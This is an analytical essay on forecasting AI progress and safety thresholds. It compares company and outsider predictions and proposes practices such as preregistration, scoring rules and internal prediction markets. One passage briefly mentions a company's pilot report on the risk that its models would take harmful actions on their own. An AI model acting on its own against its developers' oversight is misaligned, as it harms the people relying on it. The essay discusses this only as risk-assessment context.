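C is the computing power used in training, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how large C became. Researchers estimate a, b and c by training small models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was very accurate.

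OpenAI also tried to predict an ability, the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Larger models had been doing worse on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

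Abilities can be hard to foresee because many tasks require many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. On a 50-step task, a model that makes mistakes on 10 percent of steps succeeds 0.5 percent of the time. Halving the error rate to 5 percent raises the success rate to 8 percent, and two more halvings raise it to 28 and then 53 percent. Someone who looks only at completed tasks will see almost no progress and then a sudden rise, even though the error rate has improved steadily.

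Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability disappear when researchers give models partial credit. This helps forecasters, but a safety team still needs to know when a model will be able to complete the whole task. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to make a biological weapon, or which would be hardest for a model.

### Task length and rare behavior

The best-known measure for forecasting AI abilities is now METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a person. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, though the pace may have been faster for the latest models.

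That trend underestimated the following year's progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of about an hour and a half, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later. A doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of 4.9 hours, less than half the actual result. A doubling time of four months fits the result, and Anthropic was using it by mid-2026. The company predicted that models could handle tasks of several days in 2026 and several weeks in 2027.

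Progress on real work has been slower. According to OpenAI figures reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the company's agents completed only 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, and failed 75 percent of the time on complex code for running models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the companies' own records. For an 80 percent success rate, Naam finds that the extrapolated task length is 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured.

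Those ratios probably overstate the error in the trend itself. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, whereas a request from a colleague may depend on things nobody has written down. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. But the benchmark trend is a poor guide to performance on messy tasks, which a company needs to know about when deciding whether AI can automate its research.

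Rare harmful behavior is also hard to forecast, because tests cover far fewer requests than public use does. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has only about a 1 percent chance of catching it, but the public will see it about 100 times in 10 million requests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), Amodei acknowledged that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people."

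In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to better predict bad behavior that is too rare to show up reliably in testing. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce the behavior, even if it had not done so. They then measured how quickly the probabilities rose among the riskiest requests, and extrapolated to the worst request a much larger group of users would send. The method worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. But it assumes that users will send the same sort of requests as the testers, and determined attackers won't.

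Research on the internal workings of neural networks might eventually help with forecasting, since one of its aims is to predict how the networks behave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and warns that models' abilities may be outgrowing anyone's understanding of how they work.

### Ninety percent of the code

Company leaders also make forecasts in public, usually in ordinary language and without a method that anyone can check. Amodei made the best-known recent one at the same Council on Foreign Relations event, on March 10, 2025. Speaking of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code," he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it.

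Six months later, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that people put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, and Amodei may have meant only companies like his own.

About seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* considered that more generous interpretation. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic's staff merged into its shared codebase, and 90 percent on a minority of teams. Amodei had recently said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer pressed him. Redwood concluded that the prediction was probably false and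 was more troubled by the failure to admit it.

Anthropic later published its own measurement, which put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent by May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. The company explained that its leaders' figure of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code, and that its own method probably undercounted Claude's share. One year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly been too glib. By then, some engineers were using AI to write all their code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of Claude Code had not written any code himself for more than two months.

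Amodei was right about the direction but too early by at least several months. His forecast was still better than a forecast of little change, since Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Redwood estimated that it had beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means it had assigned the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability he had.

### Three other company forecasts

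Anthropic made a much bigger prediction the same week. In announcing its March 6 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan (Anthropic, 2025), the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could use every interface available to a person doing digital work.

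In early December 2026 that window was still open, with no agreed way to decide whether a system qualified. A vaguely worded forecast can come true without meaning much. In 2023, Amodei predicted that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, later agreed that he was right, but had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work as well.

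*Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that OpenAI also had a more modest goal of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, that it had reached this goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

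OpenAI judged its own success, and its data give some reason to doubt that judgment. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The announcement could still be correct, because human interns need help too and the definition allows for direction. But the definition does not state how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive, so almost any capable research agent could arguably meet it.

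Another OpenAI forecast was too slow. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI wrote, "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries." It expected more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. During 2026, OpenAI announced progress on mathematical and computing problems that had been open for years, in areas such as geometry and cryptography. These discoveries were more significant than the ones it had forecast for that year.

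Around the release of GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist considered progress surprisingly slow and was promising big leaps. Progress may still be faster in mathematics than in the ordinary work of building models.

### Outsiders were often too slow

Forecasts by people with no stake in an AI company have not been more accurate in general, although these people ought to avoid the company's biases. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

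The institute's study of AI and biological risk matters more for safety decisions. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most thought no AI would match such a team until after 2030. When the institute published the study in July 2025, tests had already indicated that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April, could do so.

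By the experts' reasoning, the risk was already five times their baseline estimate. They may have judged the danger of such an AI correctly, but it arrived earlier than they predicted. They also estimated that strong safeguards would bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent. A company that relied on their dates could have thought it had five more years to build those safeguards.

Academic estimates have also changed a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked and revised. It cites a survey whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. It also finds that too few forecasts have been resolved to judge anyone's calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens.

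In November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one with the shortest timeline had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

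The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, can look accurate or inaccurate depending on the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario. But Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work.

### Developers misjudged their own speed

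Many of these forecasts rely on what programmers report about their own productivity, and METR tested such reports in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed it had reduced the time by 20 percent. In fact, AI had increased the time by 19 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, predicting reductions of nearly 40 percent.

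The trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, because METR chose at random when the developers could use AI. It is much weaker evidence about AI today, because they used early 2025 tools on large projects where their own knowledge was unusually valuable. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers did not want to do some tasks without AI. If they kept the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the new results would understate the benefit.

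METR then looked for acceleration in Anthropic's results rather than in its staff's impressions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica (2026) summarizes the work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

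The estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check part of the conclusion.

Anthropic seems to have learned from the trial. When it published a staff estimate that Mythos Preview had increased output fourfold, it said it expected the true figure to be lower and cited METR's work on overestimates.

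### Do companies forecast differently for different audiences?

Critics sometimes say that AI companies promise investors and governments rapid progress but expect slow progress toward their own safety thresholds. The fairest test is to compare statements the same company made around the same time, much as Michaely and Womack compared each bank with itself.

The statements from March 2025 support part of the charge. On March 6, Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, without giving a probability. On March 10, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, with only 70 or 80 percent confidence, that models as intelligent as Nobel winners were "another two years, three years, maybe four years" away, or between March 2027 and March 2029. So the government received the earlier date and the firmer wording. Anthropic's announcement cited Amodei's 2024 essay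 *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

But the same talk is evidence against the rest of the charge. Amodei also said that Anthropic's models were approaching its level 3 safety threshold and that "we may actually hit that this year." Anthropic activated its level 3 protections 73 days later. Amodei had correctly predicted fast progress toward a threshold that would cost his company money.

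OpenAI's statements from autumn 2025 were consistent with each other. In late October it announced its plan for a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. Nine days later, in a post that argued for light regulation of AI at 2025 levels of capability, it said it expected AI to make significant discoveries from 2028. If anything, OpenAI gave the audience interested in regulation the slower part of its forecast, that AI would make only very small discoveries in 2026.

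In early 2026, Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing," that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in one to two years, or perhaps one to three. At about the same time, Anthropic reported that none of the staff it surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months. These claims can both be true. If a 50 percent chance is spread evenly over two years, the chance in any three months is about 8 percent:

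1 − 0.5^(1/8) ≈ 0.08.

A junior researcher should be easier to replace than a Nobel winner, so Amodei's hunch implies a higher probability for the junior researcher. The survey would have counted even 20 or 30 percent as a no, so the two statements do not contradict each other. But a reader would expect rapid change from Amodei's statement and very little from the survey result.

Amodei was more cautious about research. He told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. If METR is right that progress had doubled by the autumn and that AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI was by then adding about 80 percent to the earlier pace. In that case, either the effect grew about fourfold in well under a year or Amodei's estimate was too low.

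The most direct comparison is between two statements Anthropic made to different audiences about its threshold for automated research. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that its July models had not crossed the threshold. In early November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the same threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes this warning from the company's S-1, the document it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public.

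More than three months had passed and models had improved, which may explain why Anthropic seemed to describe slow progress to safety readers and fast progress to investors. Anthropic also told investors that the threshold had not yet been crossed. METR thought the July models might already have crossed it. By November, Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thought the company had crossed it. If they are right, Anthropic put the crossing too late in its statements to both audiences.

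Amodei has also written that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation, in the same year that Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its own models to be low. A company can consistently believe that its industry needs rules and that its own products are fairly safe, as most car makers probably do. Still, holding both beliefs is convenient for Anthropic, and the rules would also apply to its competitors.

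### The innocent explanation

These forecasts differ mostly because they use different thresholds and dates. Building a Nobel-level system, replacing a junior researcher and doubling progress are separate events, and a company can expect the first within two years while doubting that the second will happen within three months.

Wording can change a forecast even when nobody has anything to gain. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labor until 2116. Full automation also requires people to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a very long time for adoption. Even for a single definition, changing how the question is framed can shift the median by 10 to 15 years. The gap between Anthropic's two statements of March 2025 is small by comparison.

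But the innocent explanation does not fully account for the White House announcement. The statements described nearly the same ability and were four days apart, but the announcement left out the hedges in Amodei's essay and talk. Someone may simply have shortened a complicated view for a policy document, which is ordinary, but the omission made progress look more certain to a government that was deciding how much to support AI.

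### Who gains from which error?

A company's staff have a lot of money at stake. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a $500 billion valuation. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November 2026. An employee who holds $5 million in shares and helps decide whether a model is safe to release would lose $500,000 if the share price fell 10 percent.

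It is less clear which forecast would raise the share price, since predictions of rapid progress attract customers and investors but also make regulation more likely. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay. Anthropic also had a legal incentive to warn about the threshold in its S-1, because investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of that filing. The warning therefore protected Anthropic whether or not the threshold was close.

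Companies may forecast more carefully when an error would cost them money. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if a "country of geniuses" was so near. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He said Anthropic was buying less computing power than that forecast would justify because it would go bankrupt if it relied on the forecast and the growth came a year late.

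Amodei explained that he was much surer of the technology than of how quickly customers would adopt it. That is reasonable, and it means the purchases do not reveal what he expects of the models. They do show that the company leaves a wide margin for error when it would lose money by being wrong, whereas a public forecast of powerful AI that is off by a year or two would mostly just embarrass it.

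### Why a simple bias is hard to establish

The forecasts that already have a result do not all miss in the same direction.

| Forecast | Result | Would the error have helped the forecaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code within six months | Too fast | Yes, with customers and investors |
| Amodei: models may reach level 3 in 2025 | Right | – |
| OpenAI: a research intern by September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own measure | – |
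| OpenAI: only very small discoveries in 2026 | Too slow | Perhaps, with governments considering regulation |
| Superforecasters: 2.3 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Too slow | No obvious stake |
| Biology experts: AI matches top virologists after 2030 | Too slow | No obvious stake |
| METR's developers: 24 percent less time with AI | Too fast | No obvious stake |

The claim that both of the companies' errors were convenient is hard to test, because a critic can find a motive for any mistake. Predicting progress that is too fast could please investors, and predicting progress that is too slow could reassure regulators. The outsiders also erred in both directions, without an obvious reason to want either result.

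Four company forecasts are too few to detect anything but a very large bias. If 70 percent of a company's wrong forecasts predicted progress that was too fast, a researcher would need nearly 50 independent wrong forecasts to have a good chance of distinguishing that pattern from the even split expected of an unbiased company. The sample is also not random, because journalists are more likely to check bold predictions than dull ones.

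The forecasts aren't independent. If AI progress speeds up in 2026, nearly every forecast from 2025 will have predicted progress that was too slow, regardless of who made it or why. Ten such errors would therefore be little better than one as evidence of what the forecasters wanted.

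## What practices make a forecast harder to bend?

Nobody can rely on detecting bias in a company's forecasts afterward, because past errors rarely show what the forecasters wanted. A company can instead design its forecasting process so that forecasters' preferences affect the result less. Scientists, transport planners and economists have tried several ways of doing this, but AI companies use few of them.

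### Writing the forecast down first

A team that preregisters a forecast writes down what it expects, how it will test this and what result would change the plan. It writes and dates this record before anyone sees the results, so it can't later move a threshold or drop an awkward test without leaving a trace.

Some of the best evidence that it matters to commit to a plan in advance comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to declare their main outcome in advance. Standard care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so preregistration may not explain the whole fall. In psychology, Anne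 Scheel and colleagues found that 96 percent of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of papers whose plans a journal had accepted before the results existed, though researchers may save that format for riskier ideas.

A registered plan does little if nobody checks it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their original plans and found that 58 had discrepancies that warranted a correction letter.

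If an AI company worries that publishing a forecast would help its rivals, it could instead publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the document. Changing one word of the document changes the string, so anyone who later sees the forecast can confirm that it is the original. A company could still cheat by publishing hashes of three different forecasts and revealing only the most flattering one, so it should number its forecasts and reveal them all.

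Anthropic writes in its current policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. That is reasonable for models two years away, but much less reasonable for one entering testing next month. Anthropic's safety Roadmap would be a good template, since the company keeps old versions online and tries not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

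### Percentages and anonymous answers

METR (2026) wanted Anthropic's survey of 16 staff to offer finer-grained answers. A company could go further and ask for the chance of each of several results. For example, a forecaster might give a new model a 90 percent chance of scoring at least 40 on a test, a 35 percent chance of at least 60 and a 5 percent chance of at least 80. A manager can then see which result the forecaster thinks is most likely and how likely the forecaster thinks the worst one is.

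The company should report every forecaster's answer, because a summary can hide the most important one. If fifteen people put a danger at 1 percent and one puts it at 60 percent, the median is 1 percent and the average is 4.7 percent. Neither figure shows the 60 percent estimate, which may be wrong or may come from the group's only biologist.

People are more willing to disagree in private. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, volunteers judged the lengths of lines after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they wrote their answers down privately. An employee who contradicts a launch plan has more to lose than Asch's volunteers did.

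It is hard to keep 16 colleagues anonymous, though, since a manager can often guess who wrote what. One solution is for each person to toss a coin in secret and answer a yes-or-no question honestly on heads. On tails, the person tosses again and lets the second coin decide the answer. No single "yes" then reveals anyone's opinion, but the company can still estimate how many people really mean yes. If a share y of the answers are yes, the estimate is

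2y − 0.5.

The coins add a lot of noise. If the true share is 30 percent, an estimate from 16 people has a standard error of about 24 percentage points, too large for the estimate to be useful. With 400 people, the standard error falls to about 5 points. A small panel would do better to have an outside administrator hold the names and pass follow-up questions to everyone, regardless of how they answered. Anthropic already accepts anonymous reports from staff who suspect a breach of its safety policy, so accepting anonymous forecasts would be a fairly small change.

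### Starting from similar past cases

Transport planners use reference class forecasting to counter the cost overruns described earlier. They collect similar finished projects, look at how far off the original estimates were, and raise the new estimate accordingly. In 2004 Britain's transport department, advised by Bent Flyvbjerg, began requiring this for large projects. A rail planner had to add 40 percent to the basic estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for a four-in-five chance.

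The new method was tested early on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Planners had estimated a basic cost of £255 million, which they raised to £320 million to allow for surprises. The new method put the budget at £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for a four-in-five chance. The tram that opened in 2014 combined parts of two planned routes, so its cost isn't directly comparable, but the final £776 million suggests that even £400 million was not too pessimistic. Jung Eun Park's 2021 study of British transport projects found smaller overruns after the method was introduced. A bigger budget reduces the overrun without making the project cheaper, but a city needs a realistic budget to decide whether to build.

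An AI company could use the errors in its past forecasts to adjust new ones. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, predicted the test scores of its last five models and was too low by 3, 6, 8, 12 and 19 points. It expects the next model to score 50. Adding the middle error gives 58, and adding 12, which covers four of the five past errors, gives 62. If the alarm is at 60, the model looked comfortably safe before the adjustment but is a close call after it.

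Five cases are not much to base this on, and if progress is speeding up, past errors will understate the next one. A team can also abuse the method by choosing flattering comparisons, arguing that its project is unlike any other, or lowering its initial estimate because it knows that someone will raise it. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the comparisons before the team makes its estimate.

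### Separating the forecasters from the people who decide

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve both the risk assessment and the plans that depend on it. Honest people could do this well, but doubting a reassuring forecast makes their own decision about the plans harder.

A stricter arrangement would give the forecasters a different boss and pay that did not depend on the launch. The chief executive could overrule their forecast but not edit it. Frankel's finding about Chile's independent budget forecasters is encouraging, though it comes from only one country.

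Anthropic tried something similar in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions on their own. It came with a critique by METR and another by two colleagues from what Anthropic (2025) describes as a separate internal stress-testing team. A separate team has much more influence when it finishes before the launch, but the company finalized this report 157 days after releasing Claude Opus 4, the model it assessed. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for that model.

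Separating forecasters from the people who built a model has a drawback too, because the builders usually know it best. A forecasting team isn't independent if the chief executive picks its leader and its members own shares in the company.

### Keeping score

A company can reward forecasters for being right. The usual method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster's penalty is

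(forecast − outcome)².

Suppose a forecaster truly believes that a model has a 40 percent chance of crossing a threshold. If she reports 40 percent, her penalty will be 0.6² = 0.36 if it crosses and 0.4² = 0.16 if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is

0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

If she shades her forecast to 10 percent, it is

0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33.

In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of

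p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so honesty gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Scoring works for forecasters who care only about their scores. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall where it would otherwise be held, and may gain more from the booking than they lose in score by exaggerating the chance of rain.

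Shading the forecast adds 0.09 points to the forecaster's expected penalty compared with an honest forecast, and the gain from a launch easily outweighs that. If the company charges her $10,000 per point, shading costs her $900 on average. If the shaded forecast secures a launch worth $50,000 to her in shares and bonuses, she gains by shading. Deterring her would take a charge of about $556,000 per point, and at that rate even an honest forecaster would expect to lose $133,000 on this one question.

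The temptation is stronger near a threshold. If the company will halt the launch at 35 percent or above, she only has to report 34 percent to avoid a halt. That raises her expected penalty by 0.06², or 0.0036 points, which is $36 at $10,000 a point.

Boutilier proposes compensating experts for what they would lose if their forecasts led to a halt. If a forecaster stands to gain $50,000 when the project goes ahead, the company pays her $50,000 whenever her forecast leads to a halt. She then gains the same either way, so her only remaining incentive is to earn a good score for accuracy. The company has to know her stake, since paying too much would reward false alarms. Boutilier shows that even a rough estimate of the stake limits how far she will distort her forecast, especially if the penalty for small distortions is steepest near the point where the decision changes. But it is hard to put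 a dollar value on an employee's belief that the world is safer with this company in the lead.

Scores also take a long time to show which forecasters are honest. If a model has a 40 percent chance of crossing a threshold, a forecaster who says 10 percent will score better than an honest one who says 40 percent whenever the model doesn't cross, which is 60 percent of the time. Over six such questions with independent results, she still scores better 23 percent of the time, and over twenty, about 5 percent. A company that releases a few major models a year could ask twenty questions about each one, but the forecasts would tend to be wrong together, so their scores would provide less evidence than twenty independent results.

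### Betting inside the company

In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Employees who think the forecast is too optimistic can profit by betting against it, without contradicting anyone in a meeting. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied such markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company.

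The market prices were more accurate than the companies' own experts. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 draft, their average squared error at Ford was 26 percent lower than that of a professional forecaster of weekly car sales. With only 78 forecasts to compare, a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The markets' error was 27 percent lower than the experts' for demand forecasts at Google and 8 to 9 percent lower at the third firm. These last two comparisons slightly overstate the markets' advantage, because the experts were only dividing the possible results into equally likely ranges and may not have tried as hard.

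Google's staff were too optimistic, most of all about whether projects would finish on time. Contracts that paid out for on-time completion were overpriced by about 24 percentage points, while forecasts of demand showed no significant bias. Members of a project's team and their friends were especially likely to bet on good outcomes, possibly to impress management. Mood and inexperience probably explain some of the bias, since new employees were optimistic too and prices for good outcomes rose by 3 or 4 points after a 2 percent rise in Google's shares.

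The optimistic bias among Google's traders had essentially disappeared by the end of the study period, which ran from 2005 to 2007. Experienced traders made money by betting against the optimists, and unsuccessful traders tended to drop out. Google achieved this with a raffle that offered only $10,000 in prizes each quarter and gave more tickets to more successful traders.

Managers do not always welcome accurate prediction markets. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. At Google, by contrast, traders correctly doubted a hiring goal that the company missed six quarters in a row. A senior executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing," and the executive's team then changed its plans and met the goal.

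Google's first market lapsed when its founders left, and employees started another in 2020, according to *Mantic Monday*. No AI company appears to have publicly tied such a market to a safety threshold. One obstacle is secrecy. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, because the prices would have been inside information. Anthropic has had the same problem since its shares began trading publicly in November 2026. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are also rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on public sites. A small market open only to staff who already have access to such information would reduce the danger. The third firm's prices showed almost no bias with only 57 traders, but they concerned outside events such as commodity prices.

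### When a forecast leads to a halt

If forecasters give a model a 30 percent chance of causing a serious incident and the company shelves it, nobody will find out whether it would have caused one. Forecasters' false alarms are therefore never discovered, although their mistakes in calling a model safe might be. A company that wants to dismiss its cautious forecasters can then point out that none of their warnings came true.

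Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, because no one can tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether a decision would change that chance. A company might ask for the chance of a serious incident within six months if it releases the model now, and the chance if it waits for better safeguards. It can score only the forecast for the option it chooses.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who read them as predictions of what a decision will cause. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would cause an incident 30 percent of the time and a safe one 1 percent of the time. If the company releases the model immediately, the risk of an incident is 6.8 percent. But if forecasters know that the company will release the model only if it passes a final test that catches three-quarters of dangerous models, their forecast of an incident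 given release should be only 2.7 percent. A manager who saw that figure and skipped the test to save time would be taking the 6.8 percent risk.

In a decision market, a term coined by the economist Robin Hanson, employees bet on the results of each option, the company takes the option with the best forecast, and everyone who bet on the other option gets a refund. This can give traders a reason to lie. Suppose the market puts the chance of avoiding an incident at 80 percent if the company releases a model now and 40 percent if it delays. One trader knows that the true figures are 85 and 80 percent. Her expected reward is the square of the error she corrects in the forecast for the option the company takes. If she is honest, the company releases the model and she earns 0.05², or 0.0025. If she instead lowers the forecast for releasing to 70 percent and raises the forecast for delaying to its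 true 80 percent, the company takes the worse option, delaying, and she earns 0.4², or 0.16, which is 64 times as much.

To fix this, economists have proposed sometimes choosing at random. If the company takes the better-looking option 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time, it can multiply rewards for the rarer option by 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, traders expect the same reward for correcting either forecast and gain nothing by changing the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that the company can strongly favor the best option as long as every option has some chance of being chosen.

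But then the company must occasionally do what its own forecasters advise against. That would do little harm in choosing a website design, but it would be indefensible for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. The company would also learn very little from the lottery, since with four decisions a year it would pick the rarer option about once in five years. And traders would have to believe that the chief executive would accept an unwelcome result rather than find a reason to draw again.

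Randomizing extra checks makes more sense. A company could randomly select some of the models it has judged safe and test them again in much more depth, as tax authorities do when they audit some returns at random. That would expose cases where the company had wrongly ruled out a danger, without releasing anything dangerous.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes another solution, which is to forecast something the company will observe whatever it decides. Ford did this when its employees bet on whether new features would appeal to focus groups. Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, so it could score every bet. It later said it had dropped an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because of the trading. But the forecasts were not very good, and traders badly overrated features that their colleagues felt lukewarm about. The version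 of the market that economists could study ended after about two weeks.

An AI company could ask forecasters to predict the score a model will get when a separate team retests it in six months, and then run that test even if the model is shelved. A test score is only a proxy for harm, and developers may learn to train for the test. But forecasters who warned about a shelved model would at least find out whether the score they predicted was right.

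Even a good forecast may have no effect. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal market, writes in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) that the forecasting site Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with minimal effect on institutions. Metaculus also tried conditional forecasts, but decision-makers did not use them. A company therefore needs to decide in advance what it will do with a forecast's result.

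### A protocol for one release

Larkfield could combine most of these practices for its next model. As before, a score of 60 on the laboratory troubleshooting test sets off the alarm, and a score of 80 would mean real danger.

1. **Four weeks before testing**, two employees spend two days writing the questions. Will the model score at least 60? Will a retest six months later, with the best tools then available, reach 80? They also write down the consequence: if the median forecast for the second question is above 10 percent, Larkfield won't release the model publicly without stronger safeguards. An outside administrator keeps a dated copy.
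2. **That same week**, an analyst from outside the product team spends two days listing Larkfield's past forecasts and how they turned out.
3. **Before testing starts**, twenty people, at least half from outside the product team, read the list and send their percentages and reasons to the administrator, who removes the names. They read one another's reasons and may revise their answers once. This takes each of them about an hour.
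4. **During testing**, anyone who wants to strike out a bad question must do so without seeing the model's answers.
5. **After testing**, the same twenty people see the results and spend another hour on the second question. The administrator gives the chief executive the median and every individual answer. Larkfield allows two days for this.
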